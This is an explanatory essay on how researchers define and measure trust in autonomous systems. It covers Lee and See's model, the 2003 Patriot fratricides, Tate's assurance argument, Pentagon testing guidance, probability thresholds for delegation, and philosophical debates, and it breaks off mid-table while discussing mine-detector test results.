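# Measuring trust in autonomous systems: trust as a measurable property and trust as a feeling

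## What trust in an autonomous system means and why it matters

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal without continuous human control. Drones that plan their own routes, warehouse robots, aircraft autopilots and software agents all fit this description to some degree. Most of them share their tasks with a person, usually a pilot, driver or soldier, and the two form a human-machine team because they depend on each other to finish the task. The person has to decide, often many times an hour, whether to let the machine act and whether to follow its advice. Researchers who study trust in autonomous systems try to explain how people make these decisions and why they so often get them wrong. The field grew out of engineering psychology in the 1970s and 1980s and now covers aviation, driving, robotics and military testing.

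Researchers disagree about what trust in an autonomous system is. Some treat it as an operational quantity to define, measure and match to how well the system performs. Critics answer that trust is a personal attitude, that the instruments for measuring it are weak, or that a trust score misleads the people who use it. Loose vocabulary makes the dispute harder to follow. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), a guide for US military testers, reports more than a hundred published definitions of trust in technology and more than sixty proposed measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems.

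### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The definition with the widest use in this field comes from a review of the research by two engineers at the University of Iowa. Lee and See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), defined trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Both conditions matter. Someone who does not depend on the machine, or who has nothing to lose, has no occasion to trust it. (Whether a machine can be a proper object of trust at all is a question for philosophers.)

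Other researchers define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and some define it as the act of doing so. Lee and See organise these definitions using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. In their account, trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, which means letting the system act or following its advice, whatever the person feels about it.

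People can trust a system without relying on it, and the reverse also happens. A driver who thinks her navigation app is excellent may still leave it off on the commute she has driven for ten years, because typing in the address is more trouble than it is worth. When she is lost at night in a foreign city and the app has already sent her up two dead ends, she may no longer trust it but still follow its next instruction because she has nothing better to go on.

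Similarly, Lee and See cite a driving-simulator study in which a navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Workload and lack of time also affect whether people act on their trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Inferring trust from behaviour alone therefore risks mistaking these other influences for trust.

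Trustworthiness is how much a system deserves trust for a given task, under given conditions and with given users. It is a property of the system rather than the person, but Razin and Alexander stress that it changes with the goal, the surroundings and the level of risk. For example, the same lane-keeping software might deserve a good deal of trust on a dry motorway and very little in snow.

Calibrated trust matches the system's trustworthiness and changes with it. Overtrust is more trust than the system warrants, and undertrust is less. Lee and See link each error to a different kind of harm. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Trust can also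 be right on average and still have what Lee and See call poor resolution, which means it hardly varies with real differences in trustworthiness. For example, a person might trust every function of a machine moderately when some functions are excellent and others poor.

More trust is therefore not always better. In *Trusted Partners*, a study of military human-machine teams, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) write that too little trust in a capable system wastes the system and loses time, while too much trust in a limited or untested one leads to overreliance. Razin and Alexander point out that sellers of such systems have a reason to push trust as high as possible. They see the tester's job as finding out whether trust matches trustworthiness.

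### From trust between people to trust in plant controllers

Social scientists studied trust between people long before engineers did. In the most influential account, a 1995 paper, the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that party to do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. They named three qualities people look for in the other party: ability (competence in the matter at hand), integrity (keeping to principles the trusting person accepts) and benevolence (meaning well by the trusting person).

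Engineers had by then independently reached a similar list. In 1975 Thomas Sheridan suggested that trust might govern how people deal with automation, as it governs how they deal with each other. Bonnie Muir, and then John Lee with Neville Moray, tested the idea in laboratory experiments. Participants ran simplified simulations of industrial plants, such as a pasteurisation plant with a pump that they could control by hand or leave to an automatic controller. The experimenters introduced faults, asked participants to rate their trust, and recorded when they took over manual control.

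According to Lee and See's summary of these studies, trust fell gradually after a fault and recovered slowly. A model that described this lag as an exponential decay accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance on the automation. Operators tended to choose manual control when they had little trust in the controller and high confidence in themselves. A fault in one controller did not lower trust in similar but independent controllers. The predictability of a fault mattered as much as its size. A small fault with erratic effects harmed trust more than a large constant error, which operators could learn to work around.

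Muir expected trust in a machine to grow as it does in a close relationship, from predictability through dependability to faith. She and Moray later found the reverse order, with faith important at the start. Lee and See attribute this to newcomers having seen little of a machine's behaviour but usually having read or heard what it is for.

These experiments gave good evidence that trust in machines is more than a figure of speech, since it changed when faults occurred and helped to predict behaviour. They were limited, however, because a simulated dairy cannot hurt anyone and the definition of trust requires that the person have something at stake. Lee and See answer that field studies of autopilots, ships and process plants also found effects of trust, though researchers in such studies cannot control the faults.

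### What people judge, and how

Lee and See based their model on three things that Lee and Moray had found people judge: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including its record, its reliability and its ability to achieve the operator's goals. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers made it and whether the present use falls within their intent. These three correspond closely, but not perfectly, to ability, integrity and benevolence. A pump controller, unlike a colleague, has no intentions of its own, so Lee and See locate benevolence in its designers. They add that people may still attribute motives to a machine, more so when it talks.

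Trust tends to be sturdy when it rests on several of these bases, but it can collapse when it rests on only one and that one fails. An operator who knows only that a system has always worked, for example, may stop trusting it the first time it goes wrong. Some definitions leave out most of these bases. Konaev and colleagues define trust as confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and in its ability to do specified tasks, which is close to performance alone. A narrower definition is easier to measure, but it leaves out the case of an operator who thinks a system is reliable and objects to its purpose.

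The second half of Lee and See's model concerns how information about performance, process and purpose turns into trust. They describe three processes that run together:

- The analytic process is close to calculation. The person weighs evidence about the system and estimates how likely it is to succeed.
- The analogical process works by category, rule and reputation. In one experiment participants responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, until gossip that understated the false-alarm rate cancelled the effect.
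- The affective process is emotional. A system that confirms or violates expectations produces ease or unease, and the feeling directs attention before the person has reasoned anything out.

Lee and See hold that trust is ultimately an affective response, and that feeling influences analysis more than analysis influences feeling. If they are right, giving operators accurate reliability figures will not be enough to calibrate their trust. But the evidence for this part of their model is less direct than for the rest. Much of it comes from studies of gambling, brain injury and cooperation between people, and the plant experiments did not separate the three processes.

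The model also includes a feedback loop between trust and reliance. People learn about many kinds of automation only by relying on it, so an operator who distrusts a controller and never uses it has little chance to find out that it has improved. An operator who trusts it highly monitors it less and may miss the occasional fault that should lower that trust. Small initial differences in trust can therefore grow into habits of always or never using a system.

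### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Military writers on trust return most often to the case of Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, whose crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. Its main chronicler is John Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise an engagement before the system fires, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

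Patriot's automatic mode took its control logic from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded air where a friendly aircraft can resemble a threat. Early studies, in which Hawley took part, concluded that automatic mode did not suit defence against aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984 its guidance told crews not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scuds, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step. The Army judged the result a triumph. Outside experts disputed how many Scuds Patriot had hit, 28 American soldiers died in a barracks at Dhahran when Patriot failed to engage a Scud, and there were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. Hawley thinks self-congratulation led to complacency and then to "unwarranted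 trust" in the automatic mode. He wrote a paper warning of this in 1992, but by his own account it had no effect.

Testing did little to correct this impression. Razin and Alexander report that before the 2003 war, Patriot's tests against aircraft consisted of a few intercept flights, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated trajectories. Coalition aircraft then flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Iraq fired nine missiles at areas under Patriot's protection. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, estimated that with 60 Patriot units deployed, there were possibly millions of occasions on which a radar could observe a friendly aircraft, enough for even a very rare error to occur. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) assessed how the Army had handled the human side of the system and found that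 earlier operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft. That knowledge never reached crew training. Developers assumed, without anyone testing it, that operators would catch the mistakes.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado as it descended toward an air base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the aircraft's descent met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and a symbol on the Patriot crew's display showed one coming straight at them. The crew sent the electronic query that asks an aircraft to identify itself as friendly, received no reply, and fired in self-defence. The British board found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified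 the aircraft as its flight path changed.

After this, commanders had crews put their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode, apparently to get a second look before any launch. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic-missile track, and the officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, according to Hawley, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so any launcher made ready would fire, and the first available one did. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18, and the jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

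The inquiries agree about how the crews were trained. The Ministry of Defence found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training covered generic threats more than false alarms or the weapons Iraq actually had. The Defense Science Board also found that operators had learned to trust the software, under a largely automatic protocol that would have suited heavy missile attacks. Hawley quotes the US Army's own board of inquiry, which criticised training by "rote drills", but he warns against blaming the crews, who in his view did what the Army had taught them. His view fits the Tornado case, in which US investigators found that the crew had followed procedure, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story. It fits the F/A-18 case less well, because investigators concluded that soldiers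 had broken standard launch procedures. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* noted that the public summary did not explain how.

Overtrust was one of several causes. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame for the loss of the Tornado, and the Ministry of Defence listed many contributory factors. The classification criteria were too broad. The aircraft's identification equipment had failed, probably because of a power fault that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded one set of identification codes. It also had only a relayed link to its headquarters, because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. Planners had routed returning aircraft without considering where Patriot missiles could reach. The Defense Science Board, reviewing the whole campaign, put the poor performance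 of the military's identification system first among the shortfalls and the lack of a shared air picture second.

It is also uncertain how much a more sceptical crew could have done. Razin and Alexander hold that operators in both incidents had time to examine the track and stop the engagement. For the Tornado, the British board said the crew had about a minute, whereas Hawley puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. A crew could question a display in a minute but would barely have time to read it in ten seconds. If Hawley is right, the remedy lies more in the software and communications than in anyone's attitude.

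Even so, the case fits the definition of miscalibration well. Patriot engaged all nine of the Iraqi missiles, with eight clear successes and one probable, so it deserved considerable trust for intercepting missiles. It was much less trustworthy at telling missiles from aircraft in a crowded sky: two of the 11 engagements by US units, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The Army did not distinguish between the two tasks in how far it trusted Patriot, which is the poor resolution that Lee and See describe. The F/A-18 case is more complicated. By 2 April commanders already trusted the system less and had improvised a check on it, but reliance did not fall with trust, because the officer either did not know or did not remember what the order would set off, and the check failed.

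No one measured the crews' trust at the time, as far as the published accounts show. Hawley's team began work in 2004, using documents, interviews and observation of training. They inferred overtrust from what crews had learned and what they did. This is reasonable, but the example of the driver lost in a foreign city shows that inferring attitude from behaviour is unsafe.

The reaction to the shootdowns came close to the opposite error. After the second one, the Air Force barred Patriot units from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley observes that crews facing ballistic missiles often have too little time to ask, so the order in effect removed Patriot from combat, and that it was lucky no more missiles came. The Army later added a setting that requires operators to explicitly approve each engagement, which Hawley called a step back from full automation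 in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). It also began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. But training times hardly grew, and as of 2017 Hawley was still seeing incidents like those of 2003 in operational tests, particularly when events did not go as expected.

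## The case for treating trust as something measurable

Before 2003, the US Army's confidence in Patriot came more from the system's Gulf War reputation than from its test results, some of which had shown it misclassifying aircraft. People who want trust to be measurable argue that no one should field a weapon on that basis. They reason that a decision to field or use a dangerous system puts other people at risk, so whoever makes it needs reasons that others can check. Feelings cannot serve as those reasons, because they vary between people and shift with mood and publicity. Trust should therefore depend on evidence about how the system behaves.

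The premise about checkable reasons is easiest to accept for officials. A general who approves an armed drone answers to the soldiers who will work beside it, to allies and to a legislature, all of whom can inspect a test record but not the general's confidence. The premise is harder to apply to an operator with ten seconds to act. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises US military testers, gives the example of missile defence, where operators with so little time may trust the system blindly or refuse to trust it, exercising no real judgement either way. For such operators, the checkable reasons have to come earlier, when someone decides to give them the system under a given set of rules.

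The experiment with gossip about false alarms showed that feelings vary in the way the argument requires. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021) gives a more public example. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Regulators had no use for this information, but it might well have reassured passengers.

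Supporters of this argument sometimes overstate what it proves. It gives a reason not to justify a decision by how people feel, but it doesn't show that feelings can be ignored or that they are impossible to measure. Feelings still affect what operators do, and doctors routinely measure blood pressure even though it also differs between people and shifts with mood. The conclusion that trust should "depend on evidence" therefore leaves open what to measure.

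### Three readings of "measurable trust"

Suppose an army engineer works with a robot that finds buried mines. In trials, the robot found 97 mines out of 100. The engineer rates her trust in it at 4 on a scale of 1 to 7. In the field, she lets it clear eight lanes out of ten without rechecking them by hand. Each figure could be taken as a measure of trust, but each supports a different claim.

- On the *system reading*, organisations should replace talk of trust with the system's measured trustworthiness, for which the 97 mines are evidence. Tate comes closest to holding this view.
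- On the *attitude reading*, trust is a state of mind that researchers can measure as psychologists measure other attitudes, usually with questionnaires. The engineer's 4 out of 7 is such a measurement. Lee and See's definition of trust leads naturally to this reading, and the US Army has adopted it in its work with soldiers.
- On the *behaviour reading*, trust simply is the act of delegating, so the eight unchecked lanes are the measurement. This view is more common in economics and sociology than in engineering psychology.

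The best-known tool for measuring trust as behaviour is an investment game that the economists Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published in 1995. One player received ten dollars and could send any part of it to an anonymous stranger. The experimenters tripled whatever the player sent, and the stranger decided how much to return. The amount sent counted as trust. The method is cheap and does not rely on people to report their own feelings accurately. But Greenberg and Marble (2023), in *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming*, object that losing money they have just been given does not make most participants feel vulnerable.

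An organisation can collect all three kinds of figure, and has good reasons to. They conflict only when treated as definitions of trust. If trust is defined as behaviour, a driver who is lost at night and follows a navigation app she no longer believes in trusts the app, which seems wrong. If trust is defined as a property of the system, her opinion of the app is irrelevant. The concept of calibrated trust requires at least two of the figures, one for the person's attitude and one for the system's trustworthiness.

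### Tate's case for assurance

David Tate is an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. He wrote his paper for the Pentagon's research and engineering office when officials and company executives were calling for engineers to "build in" trust. He thinks this phrase confuses several problems that have little in common.

He begins with a definition of trustworthiness. A system is trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

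1. When people employ it correctly, it dependably does well what its designers intended.
2. When people employ it correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things.
3. The people who are meant to work with it dependably employ it correctly.

The condition about the people is the unusual one. Tate gives the example of a self-driving car that sometimes needs its driver to act suddenly and decisively after hours of boredom. The car might perform exactly as its engineers intended and still fall short, because people are very bad at watching a machine they have no part in running. He also cites mammogram-reading software that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments. In ordinary clinical use, it raised costs without improving detection, and in some cases patients did worse. Some researchers blame a "laboratory effect", in which people behave differently when they know they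 are in a study.

Tate calls a system *assured* when the authorities responsible for it have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. This depends on who the authorities are, how much confidence the risks and benefits require, and how much confidence the evidence supports. The usual way to present the justification is an assurance case, a structured argument from test results and other evidence that the system is fit for a stated use. Tate compares the present state of machine learning to the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could carry.

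His case against "built-in trust" follows from this. A watchmaker can build accuracy into a watch without ever meeting the customer. Trust also depends on the person who is to have it, and different people need different things:

- A commander needs assurance.
- An operator needs to rely on the system when it deserves it and at no other time, which takes training, a good interface and familiarity as well as test data.
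- A legislature wants grounds for paying for the system.
- The public wants to believe that the system serves national security within acceptable ethical limits.

Tate quotes a well-known policy paper by Michèle Flournoy and two co-authors that recommends building trust with both commanders and operators. He points out that these are two separate tasks. He is equally critical of "transparency", the idea that people will trust a system appropriately once they can see how it works. An explanation that helps an operator decide when to step in may be useless to a regulator.

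Later experience gives his argument some support. In September 2026, the US Air Force was still trying to persuade its own people to trust AI. Tucker (2026) reported in *Will airmen trust AI?* that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents would require new doctrine, training and permissions, none of which a programmer can add as a software feature.

Two things in the paper fit less well with the system reading. First, the condition that people employ the system correctly makes their attitudes relevant again. Tate accepts that a human-machine team's performance often depends on how inclined the operator is to rely on the machine, and he says that this personal inclination is the closest thing to trust in the ordinary sense. An engineer who wants to show that a system meets Tate's definition will therefore have to study its users, and may need the questionnaires and behavioural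 records that a pure system reading would do without. Second, the evidence in an assurance case may be objective, but deciding that it is sufficient requires a judgement about acceptable risk. Tate himself writes that sufficiency depends on the benefits and risks as the authorities perceive them. His proposal keeps this judgement but makes it explicit, so that other people can dispute it.

### The Pentagon's version

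The Department of Defense took a similar position in its 2025 guidebook. The section "Perspectives on Trust" distinguishes trust, a personal human trait that varies with many factors, from trustworthiness, a feature of the system that testers can measure more objectively. A trustworthy system must above all perform effectively. It must also be safe, secure, reliable, available when needed and maintainable. People must be able to understand it, it must report problems it cannot handle, and people must be able to take control when any of these qualities fails.

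On this view, testers should report under what conditions the system works, under what conditions it fails and where its performance remains uncertain. They should also report whether its interfaces give enough information to everyone who deals with it, including operators, maintenance crews, programmers and commanders. The Department of Defense acknowledges that people's experience, education, training and personality have a large effect on trust, but expects military leaders to manage those individual differences. Some of the methods it recommends measure operators' trust, but none is meant to change people's individual dispositions.

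This is a sensible division of labour, because a test team cannot change the operators. But it leaves out a problem that Tate's definition covers, which is that crews might misuse a system because of their training even if it has every quality on the Department's list, including clear displays and a working override. Much of what went wrong with Patriot happened this way. The word "more" in "more objectively" also matters, because some items on the list depend on people as well as on the machine. For instance, some operators may understand a system that others do not.

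The Department expects testers to revisit the question. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, slides that Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) prepared in support of the same testing office, describes testing as a continuing process that starts at the beginning of a system's life. If a system's software changes every few months, any measurement of its trustworthiness will soon be out of date.

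The Pentagon has also paid for work on the human side. In 2023 its research and engineering office and the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on ‘calibrated trust’ in AI* put the initial funding at about $20 million. Kim Sablon, the official in charge of trusted AI and autonomy, announced the plan the day after the Pentagon promised to field thousands of autonomous drones and vessels within two years. She wanted standards that companies could follow when offering such systems to the military. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, no established standards existed for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI.

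The Center aims to develop ways of providing evidence for assurance, which uses the system reading of measurable trust, and measures of calibrated trust, which require the attitude reading as well. Its publications divide the same way. In April 2025 the Software Engineering Institute released the Center's *Guidebook for the Development and TEVV of LAWS to Promote Trustworthiness*, by Andrew Mellinger and three colleagues. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, and LAWS for lethal autonomous weapon systems.) The guidebook is for people who develop and test autonomous weapons that use machine learning, and it focuses mainly on trustworthiness, as its title suggests.

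An Army laboratory wanted to measure soldiers' attitudes, but it found existing questionnaires too general to capture what trust in a weapon means in battle, so it set out to write its own (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*).

Sablon told DefenseScoop that trust is "a validation conversation" that happens naturally and evolves as soldiers train together. Neither a test score nor a questionnaire captures that very well. If she is right, a single measurement on the day of a test will miss a good deal.

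### Trust as an estimated probability

A number for the system and a number for the attitude are easier to compare if they are on the same scale, such as probability. In *Can We Trust Trust?* (1988), the sociologist Diego Gambetta defined trust as a particular level of the subjective probability with which one agent expects another to perform some action. The agent makes this estimate before it can monitor the action, and the action must affect what the agent itself does. In Gambetta's sense, an agent trusts another when it thinks this probability is high enough to consider cooperating. The engineer's trust in the mine-clearing robot is her estimate, p, of the probability that it will find the next mine. Her trust is calibrated if robots like this one find mines about that often in the same conditions.

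How high is high enough? Suppose that a success is worth G and a failure costs L, and that the fallback, such as doing the job by hand, is worth F. Delegating then has an expected value of pG − (1 − p)L. This is better than the fallback when

p > (L + F) / (G + L).

With a gain of 1, a loss of 9 and a fallback worth 0, the threshold is 9/10, so it makes sense to delegate only if p exceeds 0.9. At p = 0.95 the expected value is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, and delegating is worthwhile. At p = 0.85 it is 0.85 − 1.35 = −0.5, and the person should use the fallback. Changing the stakes moves the threshold a long way:

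| Gain | Loss | Value of the fallback | Delegate only if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 9 | −5 | 0.40 |

An estimate of 0.85 therefore justifies delegation when the loss from failure is 1, but not when it is 9. The bottom row describes the driver lost at night. Her alternative is so bad that following the app makes sense even if she thinks it will probably be wrong. Under the formula, two authorities can also accept the same test results and rationally reach opposite decisions. Tate observes that a safety regulator may tolerate less risk of injury than an insurer or a manufacturer, which is equivalent to assigning a higher value to L.

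This is a serious difficulty for the behaviour reading, because watching an operator delegate shows only that her estimate was above her threshold, and the threshold depends on gains, losses and alternatives as she saw them. The crew that shot down the Tornado thought a missile was coming straight at them, so waiting must have looked very dangerous. Their decision to fire is therefore weak evidence that they had unusual faith in Patriot. An experimenter can narrow down an operator's estimate by varying the stakes. If she delegates when failure means a loss of 4 and refuses when it means a loss of 9, with the gain still at 1 and the fallback at 0, her estimate lies between 0.8 and 0.9. Even this assumes that she weighs losses and gains according to the formula, and many people give losses extra weight.

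The sociologist James Coleman gave a version of the same condition in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), where he compared trusting to placing a bet. In his approach, trust is a decision and the operator's estimate is one of its inputs, whereas Gambetta uses "trust" to mean the estimate itself. The algebra is the same, but a researcher who follows Coleman will record choices, while one who follows Gambetta will ask for probabilities.

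The computer scientist Stephen Marsh wanted software agents to be able to reason about trust. In his doctoral thesis, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (1994), he gave trust a value from −1, for complete distrust, up to but not including 1. He excluded 1 because blind trust involves no weighing of the situation. An agent multiplies its general trust in another agent by the usefulness and importance of the situation. It cooperates if the result exceeds a threshold, which goes up with perceived risk and down with the other agent's perceived competence. Marsh showed that a machine could compute something that plays the role of trust. But his figures are not probabilities, and nobody can check the result directly against a success rate because it includes usefulness and importance. Gambetta's simpler definition works better for calibration.

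This definition is simple, but like others based on performance alone, it doesn't account for objections to a system's purpose. It also leaves out feeling, which Lee and See consider central to trust. For example, a person may put the chance of a safe landing well above 0.99 and still be afraid during the flight.

### Can a machine deserve trust?

Some philosophers think the project begins with a mistake. The classic source is Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, as the story goes, could set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had overslept one day, they might have been disappointed but not betrayed, because they were relying on his habits, not his goodwill toward them. For Baier, trusting someone means accepting that they could harm us and expecting that they will not want to.

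Karen Jones developed this idea in *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (1996). She describes trust as optimism about another person's goodwill and competence, and an expectation that the person will be moved by the thought that we are counting on them. She also holds that this optimism affects how we interpret the person's actions, so it can survive much contrary evidence.

Mark Ryan applied such accounts to artificial intelligence in *In AI We Trust* (2020). He argues that AI cannot be a proper object of trust on any account that requires goodwill or moral obligation, because it has no emotions and no one can hold it responsible for what it does. AI can satisfy a "rational" account, on which trust is a prediction about performance, but Ryan considers such a prediction only reliance.

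These arguments do little to weaken the system reading. Tate's three conditions do not include goodwill, and a regulator who learned that the robot has no feelings for the engineer would have no reason to change the test plan. At most, the regulator should find another word for "trustworthiness". The arguments are a bigger problem for the behaviour reading. Kant's neighbours would have set their clocks by him whether they trusted him or only relied on him, so a record of their behaviour could not be used to distinguish trust from reliance.

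Even if the objection is right, researchers can still measure trust as an attitude toward robots, just as a psychologist can measure people's fear of ghosts without believing in ghosts. Greenberg and Marble, who sympathise with the philosophers, also note that people respond socially even to simple computers. But the objection threatens calibration. If no machine can merit trust in Baier's sense, any amount of such trust is too much, and there is no correct level for a questionnaire score to match. A defender of the attitude reading therefore has to define trust as something less demanding, such as the expectation in Lee and See's definition, and make sure that the questionnaire measures that.

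Greenberg and Marble reach a similar position from the engineering side. They argue that a machine can have neither benevolence nor integrity of its own, two of the three qualities that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman listed, and that the third, ability, amounts to predictable performance, or reliability. They therefore question what the word "trustworthiness" adds. They also argue that people have little reason to think machines understand human vulnerability, because machines have nothing to lose. They propose replacing trust calibration with "reliance calibration", which would compare how reliable a person thinks a system is with how reliable it has proved to be.

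Changing the word avoids the philosophical dispute and has few practical drawbacks. But the new term is slightly misleading, because perceived reliability is a belief, while reliance, as this field usually uses the word, is something people do. A researcher who adopted the term would still have to ask operators what they believe, and so would still be measuring an attitude. The change also narrows the subject to performance.

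Greenberg and Marble defend the distinction between trust and reliability with another, less convincing argument. They say that trust is a learned response, and that psychologists have found that a response that is always rewarded disappears quickly when the reward stops. A person might therefore stop trusting a machine that works 999 times out of 1,000 the first time it fails, but keep trusting a less reliable machine whose failures they understand. Greenberg and Marble infer this from research on learning and offer no experiment on machines. In the plant-control studies that Lee and See reviewed, trust fell gradually after a fault. Operators did, however, cope better with errors they could learn to predict, which fits the advice to tell people when and how a system fails.

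C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022) that much of what we call trust has nothing to do with goodwill. On his view, to trust something is to rely on it without questioning whether it is reliable. A climber who trusts her rope has stopped asking whether it will hold, which frees her to think about the rock. People can take this attitude to ropes, phones and the ground under their feet, and can feel something like betrayal when these things fail them. If Nguyen is right, people can literally trust machines.

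Nguyen's account rescues the attitude reading from Baier and Jones, but it is hard to reconcile with Gambetta's probabilities. An operator who keeps recalculating p is still questioning the machine, so she does not trust it in Nguyen's sense, even if her estimate is 0.99. Researchers using his account would ask her in a questionnaire how often she thinks about the machine's reliability, and would count how often she checks its work. The Patriot crews are an awkward case for the account, because their training produced something close to an unquestioning attitude. The climber shows how such an attitude can be justified. She inspects the rope before she leaves the ground and retires it after a bad fall, and these checks entitle her to forget about it in between. An operator could likewise stop questioning a machine within the conditions that testers had covered.

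An autonomous weapon may leave those conditions, which is the concern of Roff and Danks in *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*. They distinguish two kinds of trust that soldiers need. *Thin* trust is confidence about what something will do in familiar conditions, and it is enough for a rifle or a truck. *Thick* trust rests on knowing why someone acts as they do, and soldiers need to have it in each other because training cannot cover every situation they will meet. Roff and Danks consider near-future weapons that choose their own targets, respond to changes of context and plan beyond their immediate goal. Such a weapon may do something new even in a familiar setting, so thin trust is hard to achieve. It has no human beliefs or desires, so soldiers cannot easily form thick trust by asking for its reasons. Roff and Danks conclude that for such weapons more autonomy leads to less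 trust.

Unlike Baier's argument, this one bears directly on the system reading. The robot's 97 mines out of 100 are evidence about ground like the test site. If the robot adapts its behaviour to new ground, the figure may be weak evidence of what it will do there, and the estimate p used in the delegation threshold then has no solid basis. Questionnaires and records of behaviour escape this objection, since soldiers will have attitudes and make choices whatever the weapon does, but no one could tell whether those attitudes were calibrated.

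Roff and Danks suggest giving each weapon a specialist handler, as armies do with dogs, having the whole unit train with it, and changing how armies develop and buy such systems so that everyone involved understands them. The comparison with dogs suggests that thick trust may need less than they first imply. A handler cannot ask a dog for its reasons either, but after months of working together she can often tell what it will do in a place new to them both, because she has a rich record of its behaviour across many situations. Testers could try to build a similar record for a machine, although a software update can change a machine overnight in a way that has no parallel in dogs.

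## Measuring how trustworthy the system is

Whether an operator trusts a machine too much or too little depends on how well the machine performs, which testers have to measure. They need to report success rates for stated tasks and conditions, each with a realistic margin of error, and list the conditions they have not tested.

### From a task to a table of results

Testers begin by stating the task in terms specific enough to test, such as "finds anti-tank mines buried up to 20 centimetres deep, in daylight, at walking pace" rather than "clears mines". The Department of Defense counts vague, incomplete and untestable requirements among the main difficulties of testing autonomous systems, and it wants testers present while the requirements are still being written. The way a system does a task can also matter as much as the result. A robot that finds every mine still fails if it keeps swerving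 into the next lane, where soldiers are working.

Testers then choose measures of success and harm. A mine detector can miss a mine, which may kill someone, or raise a false alarm, which wastes time. An overall accuracy figure combines the two errors and can be very misleading when the events to be detected are rare. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, lists an experiment with an aid that was right 95% of the time. It detected only 40% of the events it was meant to find, and 60% of its alerts were false. Most trials contained no event, so an aid that never raised an alarm would have scored about as well.

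Testers must next choose which conditions to sample. The Department of Defense lists weather, terrain, clutter, enemy action and the behaviour of teammates, and estimates that the possible combinations could easily number in the billions or trillions. Testers cannot try them all, so they choose combinations that reveal as much as possible. Five soils, four types of mine, three levels of moisture and two levels of light make 120 combinations, but 20 well-chosen trials can include every possible pair of settings. These trials may still miss a failure that occurs only when three particular settings combine.

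The Department also recommends working in rounds. Testers run large batches of cheap simulations to find where performance starts to break down, then spend their expensive live trials near that boundary, because they learn little from trials that are sure to succeed or fail. This saves money, but because the testers deliberately choose hard cases, the overall success rate in testing is a poor estimate of the success rate in the field. They should therefore report the results for each condition separately.

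Suppose that the 100 mines in the trials of the mine-clearing robot, of which it found 97, lay in two kinds of ground:

| Condition | Mines found | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry sand | 60 of 60 | 100% | 94% to 100% |
| Wet clay | 37 of 40 | 92.5% | 80% to 98% |
| Snow | No trials | Unknown | Unknown |

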